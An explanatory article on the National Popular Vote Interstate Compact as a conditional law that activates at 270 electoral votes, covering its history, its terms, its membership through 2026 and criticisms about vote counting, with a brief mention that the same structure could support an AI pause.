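# The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact as a law that waits for other states, and as a model for a conditional AI pause

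## The Electoral College, interstate compacts and conditional laws

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is an agreement among US states to change how the country elects its president without amending the Constitution. Each state that enacts it promises to appoint presidential electors who will vote for the candidate who wins the most votes nationwide, even if that candidate lost the state. The promise takes effect only once the member states together have enough electors to decide the election, so a legislature can pass the law years before it applies. The same structure could be used for any measure that a legislature would want only if others adopted it too. One such measure is an AI pause, a legal halt to developing or training AI systems above a stated level of capability or computing power.

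### How Americans elect a president

Americans elect their president indirectly, through the Electoral College. In November of every fourth year they vote, state by state, for slates of electors, and in December the electors vote for president. Each state has as many electors as it has senators and representatives in Congress, and the District of Columbia has three, for a total of 538. A candidate needs a majority, 270, to win. If nobody reaches that number, the House of Representatives elects the president. Electors nearly always vote for the candidate on whose slate they ran, and in *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020) the Supreme Court upheld state laws that require them to.

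The Constitution lets each state's legislature decide how to appoint its electors. Forty-eight states and the District of Columbia use winner-take-all, which means the candidate with the most votes there gets all of the electors. Maine and Nebraska award some of theirs by congressional district. Winner-take-all is therefore a product of state law. Only three states used it in the first presidential election, in 1789, according to National Popular Vote, the advocacy organisation that drafted the compact and campaigns for it. The others adopted it over the next half-century, because a state that divided its electors gave candidates less to win than a state that did not. Under winner-take-all, a campaign gains nothing from extra votes in a state it is sure to win or lose, so it spends its effort in swing states, which either major party could win.

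The Electoral College can also elect the candidate who lost the popular vote. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency by 271 electoral votes to 266, although Al Gore received about 537,000 more votes nationwide. This had last happened in 1888, and it happened again in 2016, when Donald Trump won with nearly 2.9 million fewer votes than Hillary Clinton.

### Why reformers gave up on an amendment

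The direct remedy would be to amend the Constitution, which people have been trying to do since 1800. The Congressional Research Service, in *The National Popular Vote (NPV) Initiative* (2019), counted more than 700 proposals in Congress to reform or abolish the Electoral College. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and then ratification by three-quarters of the states, currently 38, so any 13 states can block it, regardless of their population.

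Congress came closest to reforming the Electoral College in the decades after the Second World War. Its judiciary committees held hearings on the subject 17 times between 1948 and 1979. The Senate approved a reform amendment by two-thirds on two occasions and the House on one, but the two chambers never did so during the same Congress. The House overwhelmingly approved a direct-election amendment in 1969, with President Nixon's backing, but it failed in the Senate a year later, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Abolish the Electoral College?* After another defeat on the Senate floor in 1979, the proposals dwindled and eventually stopped.

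The 2000 election did not revive them. Congress provided money and standards for voting machinery but left the Electoral College alone. A visitor pressed Jimmy Carter, the honorary chairman of a national commission on election reform, to take up the question. Carter said it was "a waste of time", the visitor later recalled in the Los Angeles Times, *Here's Hoping for Chaos on Tuesday* (2004). Carter expected the institution to last another 200 years. Reformers who shared his view of the amendment process but not his conclusion turned to the power that state legislatures already had over their own electors.

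### Compacts, conditional laws and assurance contracts

An interstate compact is an agreement between states that each of them enacts as a statute. It therefore binds the state's own officials, and a court can order them to carry it out. It is also a contract with the other member states, so according to National Popular Vote, it overrides any later state law that conflicts with it, and a state may leave only on the compact's terms. States have made several hundred compacts on many subjects. Most address a problem that no state can solve alone, so a compact almost always takes effect only after a stated number or combination of states has enacted it.

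A conditional law is an enacted statute whose duties begin only when a stated outside event occurs. That event is the law's activation condition, and if the condition is a number, such as 270 electoral votes, the number is the threshold. Most compacts are conditional laws, but a legislature can also write a conditional law without making a contract, by adding a clause that the statute will operate if other states pass something similar. The legislature can repeal an ordinary conditional law at any time, whereas a compact may require it to follow set terms for withdrawal.

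A legislature makes a law conditional on others joining for the same reason that people use an assurance contract, a pledge that binds each signer only if enough others sign. Suppose ten boats fish the same bay. A boat that stays in port during the spawning month gives up $4,000 of catch and adds $1,000 to the next season's catch of every boat in the bay, including its own. A skipper who stays in port alone ends up $3,000 poorer. If all ten stay in, each gives up $4,000, gains $10,000 and comes out $6,000 ahead. So the skippers sign a pledge that binds them only if all ten sign. If only seven sign, those seven can keep fishing and have lost nothing. Any skipper who refuses to sign knows that the refusal will stop the plan.

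That version gives every skipper a veto, so the ten might settle for a threshold of eight instead. With eight boats in port, each signer is $4,000 better off, but each of the two holdouts is $8,000 better off, so a skipper has some reason to hold out and hope that eight others sign. The compact mostly avoids this problem. Once its members hold 270 electoral votes, their electors decide the election, and a state gains no advantage by staying out because its voters count in the national total like everyone else's.

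### From the National Vote Plan to the compact

The idea that states could bring about a popular election on their own authority predates the 2000 election. Dale Read Jr. developed it in a 1971 student paper at Duke University. His *Direct Election of the President Without a Constitutional Amendment* (Read, 1976) proposed a "National Vote Plan" under which states would separately require their electors to support the winner of the national popular vote. Read thought the plan could work with states holding 20 to 25 percent of the electoral votes, or 108 to 135, rather than a majority. If 108 votes went automatically to the popular-vote winner, the loser would have to carry 63 percent of the remaining 430 to reach 270, which Read considered a remote prospect. He also hoped that the first states to act would draw campaigns toward a national strategy, which he thought was reason enough to begin.

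The 2000 election shows a flaw in Read's arithmetic. If states that Gore carried, with 108 electoral votes among them, had adopted Read's plan beforehand, Gore would have gained no electoral votes. Bush would still have become president, because he won 271 of the other 430, or 63 percent. A small bloc helps the popular-vote winner only if it includes states that he lost.

National Popular Vote argues that if only states favoring one party make the pledge, it can only help the other party. If reliably Democratic states with 150 electoral votes pledged them unconditionally to the popular-vote winner, a Republican who won the popular vote would gain 150 electors from states he did not carry. The pledge would add nothing for a Democrat who won the popular vote but was losing in the Electoral College, because he would already have those electors. A Democratic legislature therefore has no reason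 to make the pledge. Once member states hold 270 votes, this asymmetry disappears, because the popular-vote winner becomes president no matter which states have joined. This is a stronger argument for a threshold than the general worry about going first, and it explains why the threshold has to be a majority of electoral votes.

In the 1990s, Charles Schumer, then a New York congressman, suggested that New York and Texas pool their electoral votes by compact. New York had 33 votes and Texas had 32, and each state was safe for a different party, so the combined bloc would have been competitive and larger than California's. Schumer wanted to draw presidential campaigns to the two states, not to establish a national popular vote. Texas Republicans did not take up the offer.

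The trigger appears in a mailing-list exchange among electoral reformers in the last two days of 2000, and National Popular Vote reprints the exchange in its history of the idea. Brent White of Seattle suggested that states give their electors to the winner of the national popular vote. Tony Anderson Solgard of Minneapolis replied the next day that no state would do so unless the others did too. He proposed that the law take effect "when X number of states agree to adopt the same allocation plan", without specifying X.

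Robert Bennett, a law professor and former dean at Northwestern University, brought the idea to a larger audience. He presented it at a conference in January 2001 and published it that spring in *The Green Bag*, a law journal, arguing that legislatures could use their existing power over electors to bring about a popular election without an amendment. It is harder to establish whether he made the pledge conditional in that paper. National Popular Vote credits Bennett and the Amar brothers jointly with two versions, one in which single states act regardless of the others and one built on pairs of states of equal size and opposite politics, but does not say who proposed which. In The Daily Northwestern's *Popular vote should be king professor says* (2006), Bennett described a voluntary scheme among "a certain number of states", drawn from both parties. It would give the popular-vote winner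 a cushion of about 100 electoral votes, and he said this winner would "in all likelihood" take the presidency. Because the cushion only makes that result likely, the scheme is closer to Read's plan than to a law that takes effect once the participating states have 270 electoral votes.

In *How to Achieve Direct National Election of the President*, an online column of 28 December 2001, the brothers and law professors Akhil Reed Amar and Vikram David Amar pointed out that the eleven most populous states would have 271 electoral votes between them after the 2000 census. Those eleven could decide every presidential election even if the other 39 states stayed out, and so could any other group of states with as many votes.

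They then asked why a state like New Jersey, which had 15 electors, would agree. If it divided them in proportion to its vote, the difference between a bad defeat and a large victory would be three electors, and the state would matter no more to a campaign than Wyoming. If the state abandoned winner-take-all on its own, that would be "the electoral equivalent of unilateral disarmament". Pledging all 15 electors to the national winner would be worse, because a candidate could lose New Jersey badly and still collect them, while the state would have no assurance that its votes would be enough to put the national winner in office.

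The Amars proposed a model statute under which a state would choose electors loyal to the national popular vote winner "if and only if" other states, with enough electors to bring the total to at least 270, enacted laws guaranteeing the same. Until then, the state would keep its existing system. They conceded that a candidate might in theory win while losing all eleven of the big states, but dismissed this as unrealistic. They worried more about states outside the arrangement, which might let 17-year-olds vote to increase their totals, or stop holding a popular vote altogether. As one remedy, they suggested, not very seriously, that the cooperating states run their own national vote under uniform rules, with the television journalist Jim Lehrer hearing the final appeals.

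They had written a conditional law and, in the economic sense, an assurance contract, but they did not intend an interstate compact. They stressed that each state would keep "complete unilateral freedom to switch back" before any future election.

John Koza and Barry Fadem turned the idea into a compact. Koza had co-founded Scientific Games, which invented the instant lottery ticket, and Fadem became president of National Popular Vote. The two had talked about using state laws in this way during Ross Perot's independent candidacy in 1992, though without a compact or a threshold in mind. They and their co-authors began drafting in September 2004, and say that they learned of the professors' work only after finishing the text. They presented the compact at the National Press Club in Washington on 23 February 2006, in a book called *Every Vote Equal*, alongside former members of Congress from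 both parties. The first state joined the following year, although Kenneth Janda, a political scientist at Northwestern, had told The Daily Northwestern that he could not imagine any state "buying into that".

National Popular Vote maintains that no earlier proposal depended on states with a majority of the electoral votes passing identical laws, and that nobody had drafted legislative language. The Amars' column contradicts the second claim and nearly contradicts the first, because they asked for laws with the same guarantee, if not the same wording, and set the threshold at 270 electoral votes. Koza and Fadem added the contract, with rules on counting and withdrawal that every member would enact in substantially the same form, and a campaign to get legislatures to pass it.

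By December 2026, eighteen states and the District of Columbia had enacted the compact. Together they had 222 electoral votes, 48 short of the 270 needed for it to take effect. In the November elections, Democrats won full control of government in five more states, which have enough votes to carry the compact past 270 before the 2028 presidential election if their legislatures choose to join.

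## What the compact says and how it would take effect

The compact is 888 words long and has five articles. Any state or the District of Columbia can join by enacting it, and each member must hold a popular election for president. Article III sets out how officials count the national vote and appoint electors. Article IV covers how the compact takes effect, how a member withdraws and when the agreement ends, and Article V defines the terms. Articles III and IV each set a condition for activation, and the members must satisfy the one in Article III again before each presidential election.

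### The activation condition and the July 20 test

Under Article IV, the compact takes effect once states with a majority of the electoral votes have enacted it "in substantially the same form" and those enactments have come into force. *The National Popular Vote Compact*, the clause-by-clause chapter of the promoters' book *Every Vote Equal*, points out that many state constitutions delay new laws, so a state's electoral votes may not count toward the threshold until several months after the governor signs. A legislature that passed the compact in June 2028 could be too late for that year's election.

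Compacts often allow for small differences between one state's enactment and another's. According to the promoters, the wording about form covers punctuation, numbering, typing errors and the odd missing "the" or "and". The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Relative to the Agreement Among the States*, which became law in August 2010, differs more because it has no severability clause, which would keep the rest of the compact in force if a court struck down one part. Until the compact takes effect, nobody has a reason to argue over this. But if the members held 272 votes, a losing candidate could ask a court not to count Massachusetts's 11, which would leave 261. The argument looks weak, because Massachusetts officials would have the same duties on the same dates as officials in every other member state, but a narrow majority would give challengers a reason to look for such differences.

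Each governor, and the mayor of the District, must notify the others when their own jurisdiction joins or withdraws, and when the compact takes effect generally. The compact creates no commission to announce that the members have reached the threshold, but anyone can add up electoral votes, so the governors would normally agree on whether they have. If they disagreed about whether one state's enactment counted, a court would have to settle it.

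Under the July 20 test, Article III applies to a presidential election only if the compact is in effect on July 20 of that year in states with a majority of the electoral votes. The six months after that date include the general election campaign, Election Day, the meeting of the electors, the count in Congress, the inauguration and, usually, the party conventions. Candidates therefore know by late July which rules will decide the election. If the tipping member, the state whose enactment carries the total over the threshold, joined in August 2028, the compact would take effect but the 2028 election would go ahead under the existing rules.

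States have to satisfy the activation condition only once, but the July 20 test recurs every four years. If the members' total later fell below a majority, the compact would stay in effect, but the members would appoint their electors under their other state laws, which in most cases means winner-take-all. The promoters describe the compact as hibernating during such a period. It would govern elections again, without being re-enacted, once new members had restored the majority by a later July 20. In the meantime, Article II of the compact would still apply, so a member could not abolish its popular election for president without first withdrawing.

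The member states' total could fall short of a majority of electoral votes if a member withdrew, if a census moved electoral votes to other states, or if Congress admitted a new state or enlarged the House. A state may withdraw at any time, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a presidential term takes effect only after the next president or vice president qualifies. The compact requires a majority rather than a fixed 270 votes, so the threshold changes with the size of the Electoral College. If Congress enlarged the House from 435 members to 500, there would be 603 electors and the member states would need 302.

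### Why a majority of electoral votes is enough

If the members hold at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes and give them all to one ticket, that ticket wins however the other states cast theirs. No state outside the compact has to change its law. The members' votes would still be enough if a non-member appointed no electors, because a candidate needs a majority only of the electors the states appoint.

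National Popular Vote illustrates this with the 2004 election. George W. Bush received about three million more votes than John Kerry, but if 59,393 Bush voters in Ohio had switched to Kerry, Kerry would have carried the state and won the presidency by 272 electoral votes to 266. If the compact had governed that election, Bush would have won either way, because the member states would have given him all of their electors, even in states Kerry carried.

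A pledge without the threshold could not guarantee this. In 2019 the organisation Making Every Vote Count proposed the Voter Choice Ballot, a law that would award a state's electors to the national winner without waiting for the threshold to be met. According to National Popular Vote, one version would apply as soon as a single state passed it, and another would need two states with equal numbers of electoral votes. Like Read's plan, either version could leave the popular-vote winner short of 270.

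The activation condition counts electoral votes because they decide the election. The 26 smallest jurisdictions are a majority of the 51 that appoint electors, but they hold only 125 electoral votes, so an agreement among them could leave the popular-vote winner far short of an electoral majority. The twelve largest states hold 281, which is a majority. If the threshold were a number of states, the compact could take effect while its members had too few electoral votes to determine the result, or remain inactive after they had enough.

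### The 48 missing votes

The five states where Democrats won full control in November 2026 could supply the 48 electoral votes the compact still needs. Pennsylvania has 19, Michigan 15, Arizona 11, Wisconsin 10 and Nevada 6. Together they have 61, which would bring the total from 222 to 283.

The compact needs both Pennsylvania and Michigan to reach 270 through these five states. If all but Pennsylvania joined, the total would be 264, and if all but Michigan joined, it would be 268. NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026) is therefore a little imprecise in reporting that combinations of at least four of the five would be enough. Pennsylvania and Michigan would bring the total to 256. The remaining 14 votes would have to come from two of the other three states, since Arizona, the largest of them, has only 11. Adding Wisconsin and Nevada would make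 272, Arizona and Nevada 273, and Arizona and Wisconsin 277.

These totals leave different margins if a member later withdraws. At 272, losing any member would put the compact below the 270-vote majority, because even the smallest members have three votes. At 273, it could lose any one of Vermont, Delaware or the District of Columbia and still have 270. At 283, it could lose Virginia, which has 13 votes, and still govern the election.

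### A narrow majority and the next census

After each census the House reallocates its 435 seats, and electoral votes move with them. Illinois, New Jersey and Massachusetts each lost one vote after the 2010 census and Washington gained one, so the total for the seven jurisdictions that had then enacted the compact fell from 76 to 74. After the 2020 census, California, Illinois and New York each lost one and Colorado and Oregon each gained one, which reduced the compact's total from 196 to 195.

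These losses were harmless because the compact was far below its threshold. A coalition close to 270 could fall below it after a small loss. The eleven states that the Amar brothers counted in 2001 had 271 electoral votes under the 2000 census and 270 under the 2010 census. They now have 268. If those states alone had adopted the Amars' model statute, the arrangement would have stopped working in 2024.

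The next reapportionment will follow the 2030 census and first apply to the 2032 election. Its effect on each state's electoral votes is unknown, but the last two reapportionments allow a rough test. For each coalition that could reach 270 through the five states, the table shows what the total would be if its members gained and lost as many electoral votes as they did after the 2010 or the 2020 census.

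| States joining the current members | Total now | After a shift like 2010's | After a shift like 2020's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin, Nevada | 272 | 267 | 269 |
| Pennsylvania, Michigan, Arizona, Nevada | 273 | 269 | 270 |
| Pennsylvania, Michigan, Arizona, Wisconsin | 277 | 272 | 274 |
| All five | 283 | 279 | 280 |

A coalition with 272 electoral votes in 2028 would have fewer than the required 270 on July 20, 2032, after either shift. A coalition with 273 would have exactly 270 after the milder shift. If the compact governs the 2028 election with only two or three votes above the threshold, its supporters should expect to need another member before the 2032 election.

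Every Vote Equal argues that the 2030 census would take nobody by surprise, since it will not affect an election until 2032, and legislatures would have those two years to find a replacement. It also predicts that more states would join once the compact is in force, as the twelve remaining states eventually ratified the Nineteenth Amendment, on women's suffrage, after it became law. The comparison is not very close. The amendment bound those states whether or not they ratified it, so ratifying was symbolic. A state that joined the compact late would give up control of its own electors, though by then those electors could no longer change who became president.

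### From Election Day to the meeting of the electors

Under federal law, Americans will vote on 7 November 2028, and the electors will meet in their states on 19 December. The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 requires each governor to issue a certificate of ascertainment by 13 December, which names the state's electors and gives the number of votes for each candidate. The compact requires its members to finish their own counts by the same date and to send each other the results within 24 hours.

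Each member's chief election official (in most states, a board) then adds up the votes for each ticket in all 50 states and the District. The ticket with the most votes is the national popular vote winner, even without a majority, and there is no runoff. The official has no discretion over the figures, because Article III requires every member to treat another state's official count as conclusive if that state made it by the federal deadline. The compact's promoters suggest that the members appoint one or two of their officials to collect and distribute the counts.

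The members then appoint the electors whom the winner's party nominated in each of their states. According to National Popular Vote, if the compact had been in effect in 2004, California would have appointed the 55 people on the Republican slate, even though Kerry won 55 percent of the vote there. The compact changes which party's electors each member appoints, so it does not require any elector to vote against their own party.

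Article III also lets the national winner nominate a state's electors if the winner's slate there has too many or too few valid electors. The promoters borrowed this rule from Pennsylvania, where candidates have chosen their own electors since 1937. They give the example of Ohio in 2004, when the Democrats nominated Sherrod Brown, a sitting congressman, although the Constitution bars members of Congress from serving as electors. The Republicans were ready to challenge any replacement. With Ohio, Kerry would have had 272 electoral votes and could have lost one and still won, but in a closer election such a challenge could decide who becomes president. The rule would also help a candidate who won nationally but wasn't on the ballot in every member state.

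If two tickets tied for first place in the national vote, each member state would appoint the electors of whichever ticket had won more votes in that state. The members would in effect return to winner-take-all for that election, and the result would depend on the electors of every state. An exact tie among more than 150 million votes is very unlikely.

### Counts from states outside the compact

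The national total includes votes from every state, whether or not it is a member, so a voter in Texas would count as much as a voter in California. The compact's promoters make this point in National Popular Vote's *Myth about Voters from Non-Member States Not Being Counted* to answer the charge that the compact diminishes voters outside it. Pingel and Burdett (2026), in *Bill Analysis*, written for the conservative America First Policy Institute, object that votes cast outside Virginia could give Virginia's electors to a candidate whom most Virginians opposed. Any national election can produce that result, so this amounts to an objection to electing a president nationally. Counting every state's votes also creates a practical difficulty, because the members need figures from states that have not promised to supply them and may want the compact to fail.

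A state could stop holding a popular election for president and let its legislature choose the electors, as several did in the first presidential elections. Norman Williams, a law professor and critic of the compact, suggested that a single state could obstruct it this way. The drafters anticipated this by having officials add up only votes cast in statewide popular elections, so a state that abolished its election would drop out of the total. Its legislature would exclude its own voters from the count and usually hurt the candidate it preferred. The same would happen if a state had people vote for individual electors, which would leave no single vote total for each ticket.

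Concealing the count is harder to deal with, because the compact has no procedure for a state that holds an election and then withholds the numbers. Sean Parnell of Save Our States, a group that campaigns against the compact, described the tactic to a Connecticut committee in 2014. National Popular Vote reports in a later chapter of the promoters' book that bills to keep the totals secret failed in three states. A New Hampshire committee unanimously rejected one in 2020, the South Dakota Senate voted down another by 31 to 1, and a third died in committee in Mississippi.

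It got further in North Dakota, where the Senate passed SB 2271 by 43 votes to 3 in February 2021. The bill would have barred officials from releasing presidential vote counts until after the electors had met. Until then, they could have published only the candidates' order and percentages, to two decimal places. The bill was itself a conditional law with the same threshold as the compact. It would have taken effect when North Dakota's secretary of state certified that states with a majority of the electoral votes had enacted the compact.

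The House then replaced the whole text with a resolution urging Congress not to consent to the compact. A conference committee added a request that legislative leaders consider studying how to defeat it. Both chambers passed this version and the governor signed it, so North Dakota has a law opposing the compact but none that hides its vote. The leaders never carried out the study.

The promoters mainly reply that federal law would defeat a secrecy bill. Since 1887 it has required each state's certificate to give the number of votes for each candidate, so percentages would not be enough. The 2022 act requires the governor to issue the certificate at least six days before the electors meet and to send it immediately to the National Archives, where anyone may inspect it. According to National Popular Vote, a Senate committee added the requirement to send it immediately in order to prevent secret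 counts. A candidate can enforce these duties in a special three-judge federal court, with a fast appeal to the Supreme Court.

This is a good answer to a bill like SB 2271, and a better one than the promoters had when North Dakota's Senate voted, but it depends on a court acting quickly. If a governor defied the deadline on 13 December 2028, there would be six days left to get a court order, obtain the figures and appoint the electors in every member state.

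The promoters also found faults in the bill itself. Its secrecy would have lapsed as soon as any candidate asked for a recount or contested the result. Anuzis (2021), a former chairman of the Michigan Republican Party who supports the compact, told North Dakota legislators that secrecy would mean trying to silence the candidates during those proceedings. The Republican nominee would have had a strong reason to speak, because Donald Trump's 2020 lead of 120,693 votes in North Dakota would have counted toward his national total.

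National Popular Vote also argues that anyone could have worked out the hidden numbers. It applies the percentages to the state's published count of people who voted, and calculates each candidate's 2020 total to within 36 votes. The calculation is wrong because it uses all 364,499 people who voted, when only 361,819 of them voted for president. It puts Trump's total between 237,308 and 237,343, but he received 235,595. The error in his lead over Joe Biden is under 900 votes, too few to matter in an election that Biden won by seven million. Still, an estimate is not an official count, and Article III requires officials to determine the number of votes.

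The book replies more broadly that many of the feared scenarios apply equally to the present system. Presidential candidates already depend on governors of the other party to certify their electoral votes. In 2020 Republican governors certified 42 of Biden's electoral votes, six more than his margin above 270. National Popular Vote adds that one state has supplied a candidate's entire lead in the Electoral College in 17 elections, but the entire lead in the popular vote in only six. The comparison with the present system is fair when a governor refuses to certify at all. It is less convincing when the dispute is about a state's vote totals, which don't matter under winner-take-all once the state's winner is clear.

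### Ranked-choice and inflated counts

Adding up the states' counts assumes that they all measure the same thing. Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, dispute that assumption in *The National Popular Vote (NPV) proposal for U.S. Presidential Elections* (2024). They point to Maine and Alaska, the two states that use ranked-choice voting for president. Voters there rank the candidates, and if nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer those ballots to each voter's next choice, repeating this as necessary. This produces several sets of totals, and the compact does not specify which one a state should report.

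The choice of which round to report can change the national margin. Suppose that in a state with a million voters, Adams has 450,000 first choices, Baker 430,000 and Clark 120,000. After Clark is eliminated, 30,000 of his ballots go to Adams and 90,000 to Baker, so Baker wins by 520,000 to 480,000. Reporting first choices gives Adams a net gain of 20,000 votes over Baker in the national count, while reporting the final round gives Baker a net gain of 40,000. The national margin therefore differs by 60,000 votes, depending on how the state reports the same ballots.

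Maine decided to report the final round between the last two candidates. The compact's promoters defend this choice in *Every Vote Equal* and maintain that the existing ranked-choice laws are clear. Rivest and Stark call it arbitrary, because votes for a minor candidate in Maine end up counting for a major one, while votes for the same minor candidate in most other states do not. They are right that there is no neutral way to combine ranked-choice counts with ordinary ones. With only two small states involved, the effect would matter only in an extremely close election, but it would grow if a large state adopted the method.

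Rivest and Stark describe a more damaging possibility they call a unanimity rule, a state law that credits every vote cast in the state to the candidate who won there. In 2020 this would have raised Trump's lead in North Dakota from 120,693 votes to 361,819. Other states would then have a reason to do the same, just as they once copied each other's winner-take-all laws, and the national total would no longer measure how people had voted. Rivest and Stark doubt that a court would stop it, since the effect would resemble the current system.

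The promoters would again look to the three-judge court. National Popular Vote considers a certificate that credits a ticket with 4,483,810 votes it never received, and concludes that the harmed candidate could have the court revise it. Both sides can find support in the federal statute, which calls for "the number of votes given or cast for each person" but has that number determined "under the laws of such State". The first phrase seems to rule out invented votes, including those that a unanimity rule would create. It is much less helpful in deciding which round of a ranked-choice count a state should report, because the votes in every round are real. No court has had to decide either question, since under winner-take-all a state gains nothing by exaggerating its winner's lead.

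### Audits and recounts

Rivest and Stark object more generally that member states must accept vote totals they cannot check. The best state audits, called risk-limiting audits, examine a sample of paper ballots to confirm that the reported winner won the state, but they do not confirm the totals. If a state reported 20 percent too many votes for every candidate, such an audit would still find the right winner, but the extra votes would distort the national sum. Today such an error in a safe state changes nothing, but under the compact it could change who becomes president. Rivest and Stark consider the compact worse than the present system unless the federal government requires plurality voting everywhere, reliable paper records and a national audit.

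The promoters reply that the right place to challenge a count is the state that produced it, where the ballots, witnesses and officials are. Every Vote Equal lists the routes, from administrative recounts through the state courts to the federal courts and the Supreme Court. Candidates used all of them in 2000 and 2020. Once those proceedings end, the promoters say, other states should respect the result, much as the Constitution already requires states to honour each other's court judgments. This explains why an official in Oregon should not second-guess a count from Georgia, but it does not help with a mistake that nobody challenges because Georgia's outcome is not in doubt.

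The compact does not provide for a national recount either. Whether a state holds a recount generally depends on the margin within that state, so the national result could be very close in a year when few states qualified for one. Al Gore led the national popular vote in 2000 by about half a percentage point, which in many states would be close enough for a recount in a statewide race. To check a lead like that, a candidate would have to seek recounts under dozens of different laws, and in 2028 would have 36 days between the election and the deadline for certificates. Congress could create a national procedure but has not.

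The promoters think the country is unlikely ever to need a national recount. They argue that recounts are rare, change few votes and seldom reverse a result. Rivest and Stark answer that a reported margin can itself be wrong, so a large one does not prove that a recount is unnecessary. The promoters have in mind ordinary counting mistakes, which would rarely overturn a national lead. The 2000 election illustrates their case, since the 537 votes that decided Florida were a tiny fraction of Gore's national lead of more than half a million. Rivest and Stark's objection applies more to systematic error or deliberate fraud. Either would have to be much larger to change a national result than to change Florida's, but it could happen in any state, including states where neither party now has much reason to watch the count.

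One constitutional scholar told NPR that relying on "51 separate election administrators" would "sow discord and distrust", and called for uniform voting rules and a federal authority to count the votes. The differences between state rules also give opponents an equal-protection argument. John Koza, who co-wrote the compact, replied that the states already issue certified counts and that someone only has to add them up. He is right that the counts can simply be added, but the compact gives its members no way to correct another state's certified count. Unless Congress legislates, states can correct counts only through their own courts and recounts.

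## How nineteen jurisdictions came to join

Joining the compact does not change how a state appoints its electors while the members together hold fewer than 270 electoral votes. Hawaii's law took effect in May 2008, and the state has appointed the electors its own voters chose in all five presidential elections since then. When Maine joined in April 2024, Sharp reported in *Maine joins compact to elect the president by popular vote* that the compact was on hold and would play no part in that November's election.

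In the 2024 presidential election, Donald Trump won the national popular vote, but Kamala Harris carried every jurisdiction that had joined the compact. Complete Colorado's *Democrats kill off effort to pull Colorado out of national popular vote* (2025) noted that an active compact would have given Trump all ten of Colorado's electors. Those electors instead voted for Harris, who received 208 of the members' 209 electoral votes. Trump received the other one by winning a congressional district in Maine.

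### What legislators gain

Most of the states that joined are safe for one party, and their legislators complained that presidential candidates ignored them. Rick Keene, the only Republican to vote for California's bill in 2006, told the Los Angeles Times (2006) that candidates "don't bother to visit the largest state in the nation". New Yorkers gave the candidates about $76.7 million during the 2012 general election, according to *New York Says Yes to Fair Presidential Elections*, published by FairVote, an electoral reform group that supports the compact. The state got $55,600 worth of television advertising, compared with $148 million in Ohio, and no candidate made a campaign stop there except to raise money.

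Candidates would have a reason to change their behaviour only once the compact took effect, so this benefit is as distant as the drawback. But as soon as legislators enact the compact, they have taken a public position that many of their voters like and moved the compact's total closer to 270 electoral votes. *Virginia joins a national effort* (Lopez, 2026) quotes Dan Helmer, a Democratic member of Virginia's House of Delegates, describing the compact as one of the ways legislators could protect American democracy.

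The Los Angeles Times column *Gov. Can Help to Make Every Vote Count* urged Arnold Schwarzenegger to sign California's bill, calling it "a freebie" that required only a ballpoint pen. Schwarzenegger vetoed it. Signing would not have hurt California in the next election, but a governor who signs can still expect opponents to describe a future election in which the state's electors go to a candidate its voters rejected.

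### From Maryland to Virginia

The table lists the members in the order they joined. It uses today's electoral votes, so the early totals differ slightly from the totals at the time. Party control follows Ballotpedia's *National Popular Vote Interstate Compact*, with Virginia added. A trifecta means one party held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature, or the equivalent offices in the District of Columbia.

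| Jurisdiction | Date of enactment | Electoral votes today | Running total | Party control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 10 April 2007 | 10 | 10 | Democratic trifecta |
| New Jersey | 13 January 2008 | 14 | 24 | Democratic trifecta |
| Illinois | 7 April 2008 | 19 | 43 | Democratic trifecta |
| Hawaii | 1 May 2008 | 4 | 47 | Divided (Republican governor) |
| Washington | 28 April 2009 | 12 | 59 | Democratic trifecta |
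| Massachusetts | 4 August 2010 | 11 | 70 | Democratic trifecta |
| District of Columbia | 12 October 2010 | 3 | 73 | Democratic trifecta |
| Vermont | 22 April 2011 | 3 | 76 | Democratic trifecta |
| California | 8 August 2011 | 54 | 130 | Democratic trifecta |
| Rhode Island | 12 July 2013 | 4 | 134 | Democratic trifecta |
| New York | 15 April 2014 | 28 | 162 | Divided (Democratic governor) |
| Connecticut | 24 May 2018 | 7 | 169 | Democratic trifecta |
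| Colorado | 15 March 2019 | 10 | 179 | Democratic trifecta |
| Delaware | 28 March 2019 | 3 | 182 | Democratic trifecta |
| New Mexico | 3 April 2019 | 5 | 187 | Democratic trifecta |
| Oregon | 12 June 2019 | 8 | 195 | Democratic trifecta |
| Minnesota | 24 May 2023 | 10 | 205 | Democratic trifecta |
| Maine | 16 April 2024 | 4 | 209 | Democratic trifecta |
| Virginia | 13 April 2026 | 13 | 222 | Democratic trifecta |

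Nine jurisdictions joined between 2007 and 2011, and California had 54 of their 130 electoral votes. Rhode Island joined in 2013 and New York in 2014. No one else joined for four years. Five more joined in 2018 and 2019, starting with Connecticut, and only three states have joined since. The compact gained 162 votes in its first seven years and 60 in the next twelve, because most of the large, reliably Democratic states had joined early.

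Several of the later members joined soon after Democrats won full control of the state government. Colorado and New Mexico joined in 2019, Minnesota in 2023 and Virginia in 2026.

### Vetoes in California and Hawaii

Four Republican governors, in California, Hawaii, Rhode Island and Vermont, have received the compact from their legislatures, and all four vetoed it between 2006 and 2008. All four states joined within five years of the last veto. Hawaii's legislature overrode its governor, and the other three states joined under new governors.

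California's legislature passed the bill in 2006 by 48 to 30 in the Assembly and 23 to 14 in the Senate. Governor Schwarzenegger vetoed it, writing that it "disregards the will of a majority of Californians" because the state might have to give all its electors to a candidate most of them had opposed. Riche (2006) replied for FairVote in *To Governor Schwarzenegger* that most Californians told pollsters they wanted a national popular vote. Schwarzenegger meant the majority who prefer a given candidate, while FairVote meant the majority who favor a national popular vote and might well accept that their candidate would sometimes lose under it.

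The legislature passed a second bill in 2008, by 45 to 30 in the Assembly and 21 to 16 in the Senate. Schwarzenegger vetoed it on 30 September. Jerry Brown, a Democrat, succeeded him in 2011 and signed a third bill that August, after votes of 52 to 15 and 23 to 15. None of these votes reached the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, so whether California's 54 electoral votes joined the compact depended on who was governor.

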